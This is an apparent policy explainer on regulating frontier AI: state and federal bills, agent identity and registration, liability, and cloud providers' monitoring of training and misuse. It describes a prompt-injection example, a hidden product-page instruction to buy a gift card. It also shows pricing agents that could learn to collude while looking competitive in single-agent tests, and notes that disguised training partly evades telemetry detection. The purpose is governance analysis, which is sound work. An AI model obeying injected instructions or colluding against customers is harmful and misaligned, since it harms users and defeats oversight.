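Unlike these state penalties, the FRONTIER Act could stop a dangerous release. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

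This section of the bill would also bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the bill would replace an informal practice with written findings, a hearing and court review.

### Do the laws require companies to be safe?

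Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the state laws necessary steps, but objects that they don't guarantee that a company's framework is adequate. The criticism is correct, because the laws list the topics a framework must cover but leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

These laws also let the company weaken its own framework. Suppose the large developer has promised to delay any model that can break into a realistic simulation of a corporate network, and its newest model succeeds. The developer can delay the model, or it can weaken the framework, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and release the model. Illinois's audits won't prevent this, because the auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework. An audit might even encourage a cautious company to promise less.

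The group proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards in five areas, including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. The regulator would update the standards regularly, drawing on companies' published commitments and independent research, but could never reduce the level of safety they require. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could later help check compliance, but the government would still judge the frameworks themselves.

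These rules would apply to any company that has trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They have no revenue test, so the research lab would have all the duties as soon as it started a large enough run.

The FRONTIER Act would also introduce a test of adequacy, though only the very largest developers would face a continuing assessment against it. Their precautions would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak test. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the developer of almost any commercially successful model could claim greater benefits than that. Deaths are harder to include in this calculation, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. The Commerce Department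 could make the test stricter in practice by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with transparency. Nobody has yet written safety criteria that are both detailed and widely accepted, as Brundage and colleagues found when they studied audits. A legislature that wrote standards too early might force every company to copy a practice that doesn't work. Published frameworks let officials and researchers compare what companies do, at little cost to the companies. In findings reproduced by AGORA, California's lawmakers said they intended to create more transparency, but acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care and that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

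The two sides are closer than they seem, since Americans for Responsible Innovation would draw on companies' published commitments to write its standards. They disagree mostly about when to move from disclosure to standards, and who should decide. SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on its definitions, but not for any official judgement on whether companies' frameworks are good enough. Without such a judgement, regulation could easily stop at transparency.

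Setting standards also requires expert staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to examine every covered developer from the start, but accepts that the government probably couldn't continue doing this alone as the number of companies and models grows. Governments would need to start hiring well before the standards came into force.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for some developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials could assess national security risks. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026),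 the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord is in one way a purer example of entity governance than any of the state laws, because it applies to its signatories whatever models they have trained. It also brings in outside auditors more than a year before Illinois will require them. But it has no legal force, so no one could fine a company under the accord for dismissing its auditor. A signatory could make its promise to use outside auditors enforceable by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53, since California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework.

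### Will Congress override the state laws?

A federal law can *preempt*, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has since tried other routes. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national legislation, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement about preemption. None of these three is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

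Political pressure can still stop a state from passing a law. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader to oppose it. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

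The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A group of 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, objected. The clause would also have been difficult to apply, because many laws cover both development and use. For example, it might have blocked a state rule that forced a company to retrain its chatbot, but not a rule on how the company offers the chatbot to the public. The FRONTIER Act replaced this clause with one that bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Most of what the three state laws do falls within these areas.

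On 19 November Trahan changed her approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new outline would make the federal law a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

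Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, which improves her chances, but any bill the present Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That leaves them short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so Trahan will still need some Republican support.

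Technology companies want one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That may be true of AI laws in general, but it is a weak objection to these three, because they use the same thresholds and their strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue. They also let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, although Illinois accepts one only if it includes outside audits.

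Under a federal floor, people could disagree about which law is more protective. California's 15-day reporting deadline is clearly weaker than the 72-hour deadline in the July bill. Penalties are harder to compare. For a repeat violation that lasts one day, Illinois can impose up to $3 million, while the federal limit would be $1 million. For a four-day violation, the federal limit would rise to $4 million, but the Illinois limit would stay at $3 million if its courts treated the whole episode as one violation.

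## What would it mean to regulate AI agents?

California's frontier AI law does not cover the agent builder in the earlier example, but a rule about agents would apply to that company wherever it got its model. The rule would set out what an agent may do, on whose behalf, and who is responsible for the result. Agent governance, as Goemans and colleagues use the term, also covers how agents interact.

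Anthropic's experiment with an office vending machine shows the kind of problem such rules could address. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company had Claude stock the machine, set prices and try to make a profit. Claude found drinks that employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

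A limit on what the agent could do might have caught this, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities would not have, because the model did nothing dangerous. The owner could forbid sales below cost and require a person to approve any purchase above $50. Limits like these work with any model, and nobody has to predict which mistakes it will make. They don't prevent every loss, since twenty bad purchases of $50 still cost $1,000.

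### Tools outside the agent

Most safety research tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that would affect how it deals with everyone else. The paper compares these to traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on all drivers, and compares changing the agent to giving a driver lessons. The proposal has three purposes and nine tools.

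| Purpose | Tool | What it does | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding who is responsible | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company | Reduces anonymity |
| | Certification | Lets others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Some claims are impossible to verify |
| | Agent ID | Gives a running agent a unique identifier | Criminals can steal IDs or use them to find targets |
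| Governing interactions | Agent channel | Separates agents' traffic from people's | Achieves little if few agents use it |
| | Oversight layer | Detects risky actions and lets someone stop them | People ignore frequent warnings |
| | Communication protocol | Lets agents exchange messages | Spam and malicious instructions can spread |
| | Commitment device | Enforces agreements between agents | An agent can commit its user to a bad deal |
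| Detecting and undoing harm | Incident reporting | Collects reports from people and from other agents | False reports can swamp it |
| | Rollback | Cancels or reverses an action | Some harm is permanent |

An agent ID identifies an *instance*, which is one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. Two customers may use the same coding assistant, but only one may have given it access to live servers. An ID could also link an agent to any helpers it creates. Without that link, a harmful job split among ten helpers could go unnoticed because each task looks innocent on its own.

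Some of these tools, such as an oversight layer or a rollback system, help the first company that installs them, whereas an ID is useless until shops and websites recognise it. The value of a certificate depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than others.

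### One purchase by a shopping agent

Suppose Maya asks an agent to buy a coffee machine for no more than $150. The steps below combine Chan and colleagues' tools with a design by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who published it after an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

The agent first registers with an independent registry, which records that it acts for Maya and issues an identifier that works like a car's number plate. The shop can see that somebody is responsible for the agent, but not who. If something goes wrong, the shop can ask the registry to trace her.

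Maya's permission also has to take a form that other computers can check. It might allow one purchase of kitchen equipment, up to $150, before midnight. Something other than the language model should enforce these limits, because attackers can trick the model. Suppose a product page contains a hidden instruction to buy a $400 gift card. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in material that an agent reads. The agent might obey it, but the payment service would refuse the purchase because $400 is over the limit.

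A $140 gift card would be under the limit. To stop it, the payment service would have to check the type of product as well as the price, or an oversight layer would have to flag the odd choice for Maya to approve. But if she has to approve everything, she will soon do so without reading the requests.

A log records Maya's instruction, the pages the agent read, any approval she gave and the payment. If the gift card purchase goes through, the log shows that the instruction to buy it came from the web page, and an auditor could confirm this to the shop. The log also contains a lot about Maya, so someone must decide who may read it.

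The last step is to reverse the purchase. Maya can return a coffee machine, but a thief may already have spent the gift card, in which case somebody loses $140. If the shop always bears the loss, Maya and the agent's developer have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversals as insurance, where the user pays a premium or bears part of the loss. If Maya bore 20% of the loss, she would pay $28.

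Shops may resist this step because reversals make their sales harder to predict. Chan and colleagues think governments might then have to intervene, as the United States did when it let consumers dispute fraudulent card payments.

### Should the law require agents to register?

The person behind a more independent agent may not be as easy to find as Maya. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) considers an agent that could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online shop. It would sign supply contracts, arrange warehouses and perhaps hire people. If it ordered 500 lamps and never paid, the supplier would need someone to sue but might have only an email address.

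Company law already solves a similar problem. A company's shareholders may be hard to find, so American states make it register an address and name someone who accepts legal papers for it. A supplier can look these up and sue without knowing who owns the company. Hadfield proposes that the law require agents to register too, so that each has a public, lasting and traceable identity. Legislators would decide separately who pays for the harm an agent causes.

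Businesses could do much of the enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, and Hadfield suggests a similar duty for those who deal with agents. Law-abiding businesses would then refuse to supply an unregistered agent, rent it a warehouse or open an account for it. The agent could still read public web pages, run code on its owner's computer, and trade with anyone willing to break the rule. If a registered agent broke the law, the government could revoke its registration, which Hadfield describes as a form of "off-switch".

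This switch would stop the agent from doing legal business, but the agent could keep running. A program can break into a hospital's network without the hospital accepting its registration. Compulsory registration would therefore do more about unpaid debts and broken contracts than about hacking.

The comparison with companies also has a practical weakness, because software can copy itself. If 10,000 customers of a coding assistant each started 20 copies a day, the register would gain 200,000 entries every day, most of them for programs that stopped within hours. The government could register the product instead, but then the register wouldn't show whose copy had caused the harm. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want an ID system to track how agents descend from one another, and to work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't explain how to build it.

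Their design is voluntary. A shop could ignore an agent's identity, check only that it has an ID, or ask for details such as the limits of its authority. They say this needs no new law or government agency. But in her own paper Hadfield argues that private schemes can only manage relations between the parties to a deal and the scheme's members, so protecting outsiders requires a public register. A voluntary scheme would at least show what information shops find useful, but the people who most need to be traced have the least reason to join.

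Hadfield is also a senior author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The three proposals agree on a great deal, but overlapping groups of people wrote them, so they aren't independent support for one another.

### What do developers disclose about their agents?

All these schemes would need far more information than developers now publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched public sources for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve of the agents were chat products, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 automated business tasks.

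| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Published identifiers and network addresses that let a website verify the agent | 7 |
| Traffic that imitates a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| Digitally signed web requests | 1 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |

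Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were empty. The business products had the most gaps, and their makers generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The Index leaves out agents that only write code and those that companies keep in-house, so it isn't a sample of all agents. Still, a shop that admitted only agents it could verify would have turned away most of the agents in the Index. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require disclosure. That seems right at least for identifiers, since publishing one takes a developer very little effort.

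### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow such agents in its store. Browsers normally send each website a *user-agent string*, a line of text identifying the visiting software. A string that showed when the agent was active would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon's site while the case continued.

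On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim under the federal law because Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

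The result depended heavily on how Comet works. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. ChatGPT Agent instead runs in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so a court could decide that OpenAI is visiting the shop. It is also the only product in the Index that signs its requests, so the agent that identifies itself most reliably may have a weaker legal position than one that hides that it is an agent.

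The appeals court ruled only on a temporary order, using the evidence available at that stage. It expressly did not give agents broad immunity, and it did not order Amazon to serve them. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agents. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The appeals court had already sent the case back to the lower court, where Amazon can continue its claims.

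### Can websites turn away unidentified agents?

An ID only helps trace agents that have one, so an ID system works only if others refuse to deal with agents that don't. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan suggests that online platforms could block agents that don't identify themselves properly. He thinks private companies can currently provide most of the systems that agents need, though government may have some roles.

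To block these agents, a website must first distinguish them from people. Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs for this, but Chan and colleagues call them unreliable. A site could look for visitors who click faster than people do, but a developer could slow its agent down. Making every visitor prove that they are human would inconvenience the site's human customers.

Shops may not want to refuse these agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu cite a 2025 survey in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping for at least one type of product. A shop that turned away their agents could lose those sales to a competitor. If some shops use identification mainly to keep agents out, as Amazon wanted to, developers have a good reason not to identify their agents.

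Chan and colleagues propose rewarding agents that identify themselves. A shop could give these agents a separate channel with simpler pages and higher request limits. In January 2025 they warned that this might need to happen soon, before agents became good at using ordinary websites. Comet now shops on ordinary Amazon pages, so a separate channel would have to offer something better.

Rewards won't persuade a criminal, but an ID rule doesn't have to cover the whole web. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would ask for more information before an agent does something risky, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. This is more realistic than identifying every visitor to every shop. Banks already check who their customers are and refuse anonymous people, so they can refuse an anonymous agent without working out whether it is a person.

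An agent without an ID could still use cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity check and usually no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu think it is impractical to require identity checks throughout the economy. They suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly told them to use it. This part of the scheme would depend on how companies train their models.

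### Identification and privacy

Linking agents to people also threatens anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that this could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. For example, an employee might use an agent to look for evidence of fraud and send it to a journalist. If every request carried an identifier, an employer that obtained the registry's records could identify the employee. Criminals could also use leaked records to find valuable targets, then plant malicious instructions on websites those people's agents often visit.

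Supporters reply that identification doesn't have to be public. A registry could confirm that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who that person is. In the August design, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

This protects Maya from a curious shop, but less well from anyone who breaks into the registry or has the power to force it to disclose its records. More privacy also makes IDs less useful. The August design uses "pairwise" identifiers. In existing login systems, this means that each website sees a different identifier. That would prevent two shops from combining their records to follow Maya, but also from recognising that the same agent had cheated them both. They would have to ask the registry, which would need permission to compare their reports.

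Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. A reasonable rule might require it for moving large sums of money but not for reading the news.

### Who answers when an agent acts alone?

Finding the person behind an agent doesn't settle whether that person is to blame. Suppose a customer tells a start-up's coding assistant, built on a laboratory's model, to reduce the company's storage costs, and it deletes the only backup of the accounts. The customer gave a vague instruction, the start-up let the assistant delete files without asking, and the laboratory's model made a bad judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a *many-hands problem*. Staufer and colleagues describe an ordinary example of divided control in HubSpot's business agents, where HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use the agents and customers cannot inspect the model.

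In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht expects it to become harder to say who is at fault when an agent causes harm. Fault is fairly easy to assign when the agent does exactly what its user asked or its developer advertised. It is harder to assign when the agent works from vague instructions or serves many users at once, and hardest when the agent has escaped everyone's control. Leicht also opposes *strict liability*, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. He argues that developers who cannot predict what an agent will do might not release it if they had to pay for any harm it caused. He would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it.

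Leicht's argument shows that it is hard to assign blame, but a court can hold someone responsible without blaming them. Employers often have to pay for harm that employees cause at work, even though employees make their own decisions and the employer may have done nothing wrong. A legislature could treat companies that use agents the same way. Hadfield, like Chan and colleagues, makes the narrower reply that any rule the law adopts requires knowing who is involved. Chan and colleagues add that the person linked to an agent need not bear all the responsibility. The user's employer, or a manager who reviewed the agent's work, might share it.

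Some politicians would hold the agent itself legally responsible, by making it a *legal person*. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, as companies can. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu report that Argentina's Congress is considering a proposal from President Javier Milei for companies that people own but agents operate. A bill introduced in Delaware in July 2026 would create a similar "Artificial Intelligence Company".

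Legal personhood could make it easier to trade with an agent, because a supplier could sue it for an unpaid bill. But it could also shield the people behind the agent from liability. If someone set up an agent company with $1,000 and it caused $1 million in damage, the victims might recover only $1,000. Hadfield therefore says such agents would need assets or insurance. She and her co-authors also doubt that personhood is necessary, since existing law can hold people and companies accountable for what their agents do.

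### What can go wrong between agents?

Goemans and colleagues name three kinds of failure between agents that nobody can assess by testing one model alone: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They cite earlier research for this point and give no worked examples, but examples are easy to construct.

Miscoordination can happen even when agents have compatible goals. For example, a coding agent might remove a file that another company's agent, working on the same program, is about to use. Conflict arises when agents' goals clash, as when two shops' advertising agents keep outbidding each other until both have spent their budgets.

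Collusion is harder to see. Suppose two shops buy the same kettle for $20 each and compete for the same 100 customers a day. If both charge $30, each sells 50 kettles and makes $500. A shop that cuts its price to $28 gets all the customers and makes $800, but only until the other responds. If the price war ends with both charging $22, each makes $100 a day. Two pricing agents that learn from experience could therefore both settle on $30 without exchanging a message or being told to fix prices. Customers would pay $8 more per kettle than after a price war.

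Suppose the developer tests one of these agents against a simulated shop that always charges $30. The agent cuts its price to $28 and makes $800 every day. It looks competitive because the simulated shop never cuts its own price in response. The agent charges the high price only when it faces another agent that reacts to its prices.

Goemans and colleagues want developers and researchers to test agents together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. The 30 products in the Index form 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three, without counting different settings. Testers would have to choose the combinations that matter most, such as agents that trade in the same market. Almost all the products in the Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so there is less variety to test, but agents from different companies may share the same faults.

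Chan and colleagues' tools could limit the damage from some of these failures. If a malicious message spread from agent to agent, a service could close its agent channel while people continued to use the site. Escrow payments and enforceable contracts could help agents cooperate when they don't trust each other. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation between agents can harm everyone outside the group. For example, the two pricing agents could use an enforceable contract to keep kettles at $30. IDs would help an investigator find out whose agents they were, but wouldn't reveal that they were colluding.

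### What have governments done about agents?

So far, official work on agents specifically has mainly consisted of guidance and technical standards. Singapore has published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, and its standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to use them. China has gone further with registration and, as Hadfield notes, already has registers for algorithms and chatbots. A register of products is different from one that shows who is responsible for each running agent.

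Engineers have begun to design the systems that compulsory registration would need. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) describes how a registry could issue credentials in a format that many login systems already accept, so email services and other websites could check an agent's identity without writing special software. It is a draft from April that has not been adopted as an internet standard, and following it is voluntary.

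The European Union's binding AI rules apply to agents, although lawmakers did not write them with agents in mind. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the AI Act doesn't define "agent", so agents fall under the ordinary rules for systems, which depend mainly on the system's purpose. For example, a customer service agent that answers questions about orders becomes high-risk if the company also uses it to help decide who gets credit.

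Nannini and colleagues therefore advise companies to list everything an agent can do, every system it connects to, and everyone it might affect. This is good advice but hard to follow when an agent chooses its own steps. A company can make the list more reliable by using controls outside the model to block the agent from any system that isn't on the list.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a deeper problem is the Act's assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. They also argue that its human oversight requirements suit agents poorly, because people buy agents so that they don't have to watch them. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour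 changes during use in ways that the provider cannot trace. Companies can legally keep selling such agents until the high-risk duties start, in December 2027 at the earliest.

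## What can cloud providers see, and what can they stop?

An agent without an ID still has to run on somebody's computers. AI companies often rent theirs from a cloud provider, which can see some of what its customers do and can switch off the machines they rent. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should use cloud providers to help enforce rules on frontier AI. They compare providers to airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

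### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers the same four jobs. The table applies them to a laboratory that rents a data centre to train a new model.

| Role | What the provider would do | Is this feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the building, hardware and network from people who might steal the model | Yes against opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers |
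| Record keeper | Record who rented which chips and for how long | Yes, because providers already need these records for billing |
| Verifier | Check who the laboratory is and whether its work matches what it declared | Probably, for its identity, the type of work and the amount of computing power, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcer | Refuse, slow or stop the work if the laboratory breaks a rule | Yes for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

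Heim and colleagues think providers should often keep their records private and hand them to the government only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation. A law could require providers to report every very large training run. After an incident, records can also help investigators find out who ran a harmful system, even if nobody noticed anything at the time.

Closing an account is easy but crude. If 500 companies use the start-up's coding assistant and one of them uses it to attack a hospital, a cloud provider that closes the start-up's account also takes the assistant away from the other 499. Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as asking the cloud customer for an explanation, limiting its computing power, or stopping only the suspicious work.

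### What does the provider know?

What a cloud provider can see and stop depends on what it sells. Some customers rent the provider's chips and install their own software on them, while others send requests to a hosted model, which the provider runs. In a confidential workload, the hardware shields the customer's code and data from everyone else, including the provider.

| Service | What the provider usually knows | What it usually doesn't know | What it can stop |
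|---|---|---|---|
| Rented hardware | The account holder, the number and type of chips, the hours, and the power and network use | Which model the customer runs, and its code and data | The machines or the account |
| Hosted model | The account holder, the model, the amount of text processed, and often the requests and answers | Who the customer's own users are, and what they do with the answers | One request, access to one model, or the account |
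| Confidential workload | The account holder, the hardware and the hours | The code and data, unless the customer chooses to prove something about them | The machines or the account |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers often collect detailed data on how customers' chips work and communicate, to improve the service. Providers don't normally inspect the code or data on rented machines.

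Companies that host models can see much more, but they don't keep records of it for long. According to company documents that Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's Vertex AI service keeps them for 90 days, or 60 days for certain models. OpenAI also lets approved customers keep their content out of these logs. An investigator who learns of an attack six months later may therefore find a record of who paid for the model but no record of what they asked it to do.

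### A large training run and a small misuse run

A provider can recognise a customer capable of frontier training from its bills alone. Suppose that an AI chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would then take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

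The customer would need 100,000 chips for about a month. If each chip cost $2 an hour, a price chosen for illustration, the bill would be about $140 million. Heim and colleagues give a higher estimate of 5.4 million chip-days (around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days), which implies that each chip works at about half the speed assumed here. By either estimate, very few customers could place such an order.

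This calculation, which Heim and colleagues call *compute accounting*, gives an upper limit, because the customer might have trained ten smaller models, served millions of users, or left some of the chips idle. The provider also knows only about the chips it rents out. Providers would have to share records to calculate a customer's total across several companies. Sharing them could reveal trade secrets and raise problems under competition law.

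A month-long run also leaves the provider time to act. If its staff noticed the run on the first day and took three days to investigate, the laboratory would have completed only about a tenth of its training.

Now suppose a criminal rents eight chips for a week to search other people's software for flaws. This comes to 56 chip-days, about one fifty-thousandth of the training run, and costs less than $3,000 at the same price. A software company checking its own products for flaws might place an identical order. The criminal might also finish before anyone reviewed an alarm.

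Goemans and colleagues became interested in cloud monitoring because extra computing power can make a finished model more dangerous. They suggest looking for unusual patterns of use, but are unsure whether misuse takes enough computing power to stand out now, or will in future. The AISI hacking tests described earlier give reason for doubt, since an average attempt with a generous budget cost only about $10. Cloud providers are therefore well placed to help enforce a training threshold, but much less able to deal with the danger from computing power used after training, which led people to look beyond training thresholds.

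### Identity checks

A provider already has its customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Customers can falsify much of this, so a serious check needs more than these records. Banks investigate risky clients more thoroughly and may commission an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns a company. Heim and colleagues think providers could do the same for the few customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model.

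Such a check could reveal that a new customer belongs to a company under sanctions, or to someone the provider has already banned. It also gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. But it won't reveal what a customer who identifies themselves honestly intends to do, and a company with a good reputation may employ someone who misuses its account.

The provider also knows only its direct customers. When a user of the coding assistant asks it to attack a website, the request reaches the hosted model through the start-up's account. The provider would have to ask the start-up who sent the request, and the start-up may have only the user's email address.

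Identity checks are harder to apply to hosted models in general. Ansari notes that checks designed for training usually assume a few large customers with long-running jobs, while hosted models receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Governments have tried to require some checks on cloud customers, but Goemans and colleagues cite critics who say such rules conflict with privacy law.

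### Usage patterns

A provider can also try to work out what a customer is doing from how its chips behave, because training and ordinary use leave different traces. When a model answers a question, data passes through the network in one direction. In training, the computer also works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights, and repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

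Heim and colleagues describe an earlier system, trained to recognise these differences, that sorted AI workloads with 95% accuracy. They warn that such results might not hold in a real data centre, because researchers in this field had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

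Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce. The software used nine readings, including temperature, power and memory use, each taken once a second. The 1,404 test runs covered nine chip models and included training, language models answering questions, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It identified 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

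These readings reveal nothing about the content of a customer's data, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the work. But the software did worse on some training that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised, and on some types of chip that were new to it. Heim and colleagues expect any such system to need regular updates as hardware and training methods change.

Under the proposal, a customer who wanted a very large number of chips would first declare what they were for. The provider's software would check whether the chips' activity matched the declaration, and staff would follow up when the result was unclear. A customer who had declared a chatbot service but seemed to be training a model would have to explain the difference.

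These systems recognise training, so they are of little help against the criminal with eight chips, who is running a finished model, as many honest customers do. The chips may behave in much the same way whether the model is looking for flaws in the customer's own software or in someone else's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats it as an open question whether providers could use their data to recognise malicious hacking by a model.

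### Content monitoring

A company that hosts a model can examine the requests themselves. Goemans and colleagues describe a system that would automatically scan the activity of selected customers. It would keep records for inspection only when a very precise filter detected a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen, so staff would never see most conversations.

Content monitoring shows most directly what a customer is trying to do. It can distinguish a request to fix an invoice program from a request to attack a hospital, even if both use the same amount of computing power. A company that monitors content can also block an answer before the user receives it.

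But a filter works on text, which doesn't reliably show why someone wrote it. A consultant testing a client's network with permission may send the same requests as a criminal. The filter may also miss harm that becomes clear only over many requests or from what the user does afterwards.

If the customer rents hardware and runs its own model, the provider normally can't read the requests. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially realistic. A hospital or law firm might well prefer a provider that promised not to monitor its requests.

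### One alarm among a million customers

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate alarm will mostly flag honest customers. In an invented example, a provider has one million customers, of whom 100 are misusing its service. Its alarm responds to unusual computing use, and flags 99% of the misusers and 1% of the honest customers. It therefore flags 99 misusers and 9,999 honest customers, so about one alarm in a hundred is correct. If each alarm took two hours to investigate, staff would need about 20,000 hours.

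An error rate of 1% isn't especially pessimistic. Rahman and Tajdari's was 3.06%, though for the different task of recognising training. At 3.06%, the provider would flag about 30,600 honest customers.

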